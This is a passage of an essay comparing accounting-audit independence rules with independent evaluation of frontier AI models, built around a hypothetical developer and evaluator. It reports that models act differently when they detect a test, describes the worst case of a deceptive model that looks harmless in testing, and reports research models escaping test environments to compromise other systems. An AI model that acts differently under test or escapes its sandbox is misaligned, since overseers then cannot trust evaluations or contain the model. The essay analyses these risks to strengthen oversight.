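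### Few agreed criteria

An auditor can tell a brewery that it has overvalued its stock because accounting standards set out how to value stock. Assurers call such benchmarks criteria. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), which covers assurance on companies' environmental and social reports, requires the assurer to judge whether the criteria are suitable before accepting a job. If they aren't and the client won't change them, the assurer must not accept it as an assurance job unless the law requires it.

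According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), a company may develop its own criteria. An assurer therefore couldn't reject Tarn's threshold just because Tarn wrote it. But suitable criteria need five qualities, and the middle column below paraphrases ICAEW's explanation of each.

| Quality | What it means | Tarn's threshold of 20 exercises out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The conclusions help users make decisions | Partly, if the exercises resemble real attacks |
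| Completeness | Nothing that could change the conclusion is missing | No, because it ignores the gang |
| Reliability | Similarly qualified people get reasonably consistent results | Doubtful, because the score depends on when the engineers stop elicitation |
| Neutrality | The conclusions are free from bias | Unclear, because Tarn alone chose the number |
| Understandability | The conclusions are clear | Yes for the score, less so for what it says about danger |

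An assurer who worked through this list would probably ask Tarn to rewrite the threshold before reviewing anything else, whereas the Illinois auditor would check only whether Tarn had followed it.

Tarn could fix some of these faults, but nobody yet knows what fully adequate criteria would look like. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that there was no standard for a rigorous AI audit. Even a high score can be hard to interpret. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* says it depends whether 90% is excellent or merely good. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration also fell on both sides of the company's threshold, depending on the assumptions.

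Weak criteria make self-review worse, because a developer with no rule to follow relies on its own earlier judgements. They also make an independent reviewer less useful. If Wick says that a model that solves 17 exercises is already dangerous, Tarn can reply that this is only Wick's opinion.

Criteria for hacking tests could improve fairly quickly because researchers can test their reliability. For example, if two teams separately applied Tarn's threshold to the same model and got scores of 17 and 26, the threshold wouldn't be ready for use. Criteria for the risk of losing control of a model will take longer, since people still disagree about what to measure. Criteria that everyone agrees on can also be too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US digital rights group CDT, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems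 to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Models that may recognise a test

People at a company may well behave better during an audit, but the figures in its ledger stay the same, and the auditor can compare what people say with invoices and bank records. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves has to rely mostly on watching it, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

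Krywko describes an experiment, reported by Transluce in August 2026, in which researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot. Apollo Research (2026) describes the worst case, in which a deceptive model appears harmless in every test and behaves differently after release.

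Independence doesn't solve this problem, because a model could recognise Wick's tests as easily as Tarn's. But self-review can make it worse. Somebody has to judge whether a test was realistic enough for its results to be informative, and the people who built the test are poorly placed to do so.

Transluce's result also suggests a reason to use outside evaluators. If models are more cautious with AI company staff, a developer's own evaluators may see unusually good behaviour. Outside evaluators who work inside the company on its equipment might see the same, so they should vary the identity they present to the model.

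There is no good remedy yet. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of a model's use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Apollo Research recommends giving outside evaluators deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Such access would provide evidence that depends less on the model's behaviour, but interpreting it takes skills that few outsiders have.

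### Independence can cost competence

Company accounts follow a common form, so an auditor who knows one brewery's books can learn another's, though the first year's audit may be weaker. Frontier models are harder for outsiders to learn about because developers employ many of the experts and control access to the systems.

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, and that nobody can audit a role the team lacks. This requirement is probably too strict. To judge Tarn's near misses, a reviewer needs to know a lot about hacking but doesn't need to know how to train a model.

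Access is a more immediate problem. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reports that some evaluators say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Good tests are also expensive. One evaluation company considered building a harder hacking benchmark based on unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so 20 exercises would cost $1 million to $2 million.

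Outsiders may not know what there is to investigate. Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified these incidents.

A reviewer who can't check a developer's explanation has to accept it. If Tarn's engineers told Wick that poor planning caused the near misses, and nobody at Wick could check this, Wick's independent report would still rest on Tarn's judgement. Separating the reviewer from the developer would then hide the self-review without reducing it.

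Contracts or laws could improve access fairly quickly. Skills take longer to develop, but reviewers can use other people's, as auditors already do. The IAASB allows an assurer to use the work of an expert hired by the client, but the assurer must consider the expert's competence and objectivity and understand what the expert did. Wick could similarly let Tarn's engineers explain the near misses and then pay a hacking specialist with no connection to Tarn to test the explanation.

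### No licence to lose

An auditor who does careless work can face a regulator, a professional body and a lawsuit. IESBA's *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) treats monitoring and disciplinary procedures as factors that affect how serious a threat is. It also mentions training requirements, complaint systems and a duty to report breaches.

Most AI evaluators work without these controls. If Wick softened a finding to keep Tarn's goodwill, no professional body could expel it. Its reputation might suffer, but only if somebody found out, and it would still need access to Tarn's next model. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side", meaning the developers'. A relationship that would be acceptable for an auditor may therefore not be acceptable for an AI evaluator.

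Governments could create a licensed profession of AI evaluators, though the cases of Gujarat and Arthur Andersen show that a licence alone wouldn't guarantee honest work. They would also have to decide what evaluators must know and which standards they must follow. If they did this before anyone had agreed on criteria, a disciplinary body would struggle to tell negligence from reasonable disagreement. Rules on reporting conflicts of interest and keeping records could come much sooner, because they don't depend on knowing the best way to test a model.

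### Models related across company lines

The accountants' definition of self-review covers only work done by the reviewer or others at the reviewer's firm. This boundary is sensible for people, since colleagues share managers, methods and a stake in the firm's past decisions. It is less useful for grader models, because models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, or one may have been trained on the other's output.

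A rival's model could therefore pass the accountants' test of independence and still miss the same faults as Tarn's. Two models from one company might also have been trained differently enough to catch many of each other's mistakes, so company names are only a rough guide to which models are independent.

Many of IESBA's bans on accounting firms also cover their "network firms", which are separate firms in the same wider group. One could similarly define a network of models to include any that share a base model or much of their training data, or that learned from one another's answers.

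Developers rarely disclose enough about training for outsiders to apply such a definition. An evaluator can instead plant faults and measure how far two graders' errors overlap, even when nobody knows why they do. This difference is therefore fairly easy to overcome where suitable test cases exist.

### What stands in for a mind, pay and reputation

IESBA describes independence of mind as a "state of mind" in which a person reaches a conclusion without being affected by anything that could compromise their judgement. Many of its rules restrict things that might influence a person, such as fees, shares, family ties and the hope of a job, but a grader model has no salary or career.

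The closest counterpart to an auditor's pay is training, in which developers reward a model for some answers and not others. But this happens before the model grades anything, so it is more like an education than a bonus. If Tarn trained a grader on marks from its own evaluation team, the grader would probably learn the team's assumptions, but it wouldn't earn anything from a launch. Reputation has no obvious counterpart. The risk of losing a licence might make an auditor more careful, but there is little reason to expect that a grader would be more careful because the developer can replace it.

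A model's independence is easier to test than an auditor's in one respect. Outsiders can ask a model to grade the same work twice with no memory of the first attempt, as Khullar and colleagues did when they measured self-attribution bias, and they don't have to decide whether models have minds to do so. They can't repeat an auditor's judgement this way, nor can they observe the auditor's state of mind.

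Rules on money and discipline therefore have to apply to the people who choose the grader, write its marking guide and accept its results. Tarn's engineers have a financial interest in the outcome, even though a grader does not, and they could try five graders and keep the most lenient.

### Predictions that time may not settle

Audits mostly check statements about the past, like what a company earned last year. They also cover some forecasts, such as how many customers will fail to pay, but many of those prove right or wrong within a year or two. A risk report predicts how people will use a model and whether its protections will hold.

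Under IESBA's rules for sustainability assurance, advice on forward-looking information can create a self-review threat. A firm can't give such advice and then provide assurance on the report if the advice involves a lot of subjective judgement and materially affects the report, even if the company isn't a public interest entity. The rule is looser where generally accepted methods exist, because different people are likely to reach similar results. Most predictions about catastrophic AI risk would fall under the stricter rule. For example, Wick shouldn't forecast how often criminals will misuse Tarn's model and later review the risk report that uses the forecast.

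Mistakes about rare disasters can also last a long time. Suppose Tarn estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, when the true chance is 5%. The probability of getting through three years without one is 97% at Tarn's estimate and 86% at the true rate. Three quiet years would do little to show which estimate was correct, but they might make Tarn's staff much more confident in their own. Singer and Zhang could measure how long accounting errors lasted because the errors eventually came to light. An error in a risk estimate might never come to light, or might do so only through a disaster.

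Developers can partly fix this by adding predictions that can be checked later. Tarn could state how many exercises its next model will solve, or how many serious misuse attempts its classifiers will miss in a month, and have an outsider compare the predictions with the results. Accurate predictions would show that Tarn understands its models, though they would be weaker evidence about an event that has never happened. For the main prediction, a reviewer can examine whether the assumptions are reasonable without vouching for the outcome, as accountants do with financial forecasts.

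### Alarming results can be good for business

Auditors usually worry more about exaggerated profits than understated ones, although a company that wants to pay less tax may prefer to understate them. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argues that alarming results can help AI developers, even though they might be expected to play down danger. A model that can hack or scheme sounds powerful, which supports a company's claim to be close to human-level AI. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. Leicht adds that a headline about something frightening a model *can* do is almost as good if the model does it 1% of the time as 50%.

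Leicht argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often developers exaggerate. Developers also have strong incentives to understate, because if a model crosses a threshold, they may have to pay for stronger protections or delay a release. Anthropic disclosed less about how close it was to its threshold in the public version of its August 2026 report than in the private version.

A developer can have incentives to exaggerate its model's abilities and understate its risks at the same time, because it benefits most from a model that looks both powerful and safely under control. Evaluations should therefore be checked for both. Tarn, for example, would benefit from announcing that its model had solved more exercises than any rival, as long as the score stayed below 20.

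This also makes it harder to tell self-review from self-interest. An honest mistake is still the more likely explanation for Anthropic's flawed experiments on suspicious side tasks, but that explanation is less certain if reporting danger can be good publicity. Reviewers can mostly address the problem by checking alarming claims as carefully as reassuring ones, and by getting developers to commit in advance to publishing particular results.

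### Sustainability assurance as a precedent

Standard-setters already use the accountants' list of threats outside accountancy. In January 2025, IAASB and IESBA launched standards for assurance on companies' sustainability reports, which cover subjects such as emissions and working conditions. Both accountants and non-accountants, including engineers and certification bodies, can do this work.

IESBA (2025) based its new ethics rules on the premise that circumstances that threaten an auditor's independence could create similar threats in sustainability assurance. It kept the same five categories of threat and changed little more than the name of the person they apply to. Of the 17 board members present, 16 voted for the rules (IESBA, *Basis for Conclusions*, 2025).

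| Difference from auditing | Did sustainability assurance face it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Few agreed criteria | Yes | Companies can develop criteria, but the assurer must find them suitable |
| Models may recognise a test | No | None |
| Independence can cost competence | Partly | Assurers can use outside experts under rules on their objectivity |
| No licensed profession | Yes | The rules cover non-accountants, but governments must enforce them |
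| Models related across companies | No | None |
| Graders without pay or reputation | No | None |
| Predictions | Yes | Extra rules on advice about forward-looking information |
| Bias in either direction | Partly | Neutral criteria, though the main worry is companies that exaggerate their virtues |

The precedent is good evidence that a self-review threat doesn't depend on financial accounts or on the reviewer's profession. It also shows how to limit the idea. An assurer may give an opinion on a company's emissions alone, so IESBA counts the assurer's other services as a threat only if they affect the information the opinion covers. Under that rule, Wick could advise Tarn on its biology tests and still review its hacking tests, if the two were really separate.

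The precedent of sustainability assurance is of little help with the three differences that come from models themselves, because sustainability assurers are people and emissions can't detect an inspection.

Auditing's strictest independence rules also apply only to reports with the same level of public interest as financial accounts, according to IAASB and IESBA's *Frequently Asked Questions Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). The report must follow a general-purpose framework, and it must be either required by law or published to help investors or others make decisions. A developer's public risk report might meet the second condition but would probably fail the first, because no widely accepted framework exists for such reports.

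For other sustainability work, IESBA only encourages non-accountants to follow its existing independence rules. It thought requiring this would be "premature", and that extending the stricter rules might burden small firms and hold back a developing market. AI evaluators could make the same argument, which is reasonable for a small evaluator testing an ordinary product but much weaker for one whose report might support the release of a dangerous model.

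Enforcement is another weakness. Global Accounting Alliance's *Follow up to GAA meeting on 28 March 2025* (2025), a letter on behalf of ten accountancy bodies, complains that accountants will face monitoring and discipline while others doing the same work may not. It adds that much of the language comes from accountancy and may be unfamiliar to others. The bodies have an interest in this, and they say they worry that unlicensed competitors will make an accountant's licence less valuable. But their point about enforcement is sound, and it applies even more strongly to AI evaluators, who may have no professional body.

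Under the arrangement, an assurer can follow a different ethics code if an appropriate authority has decided that it is at least as demanding as IESBA's, and must name that authority in the report. A similar rule would be useful in AI laws. Evaluators could keep writing standards such as AEF-1, but a standard would count only after a public body had compared it with an accepted benchmark. This would make it harder to leave open the gaps that Bak-Coleman found.

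There is still very little evidence on how well the sustainability rules work. IESBA's *Sustainability Reporting and Assurance* lists ten jurisdictions that had adopted them by June 2026, while the United States was only considering adoption. In most of the ten, the rules apply to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

The market for this assurance also depends partly on laws that can change. According to BDO's *Sustainability Reporting Jurisdictional Update* (2026), the EU significantly reduced the scope of its sustainability reporting requirements in February 2026. If AI assurance depended on legal requirements too, firms would have little reason to train specialists for audits that a legislature might soon stop requiring.
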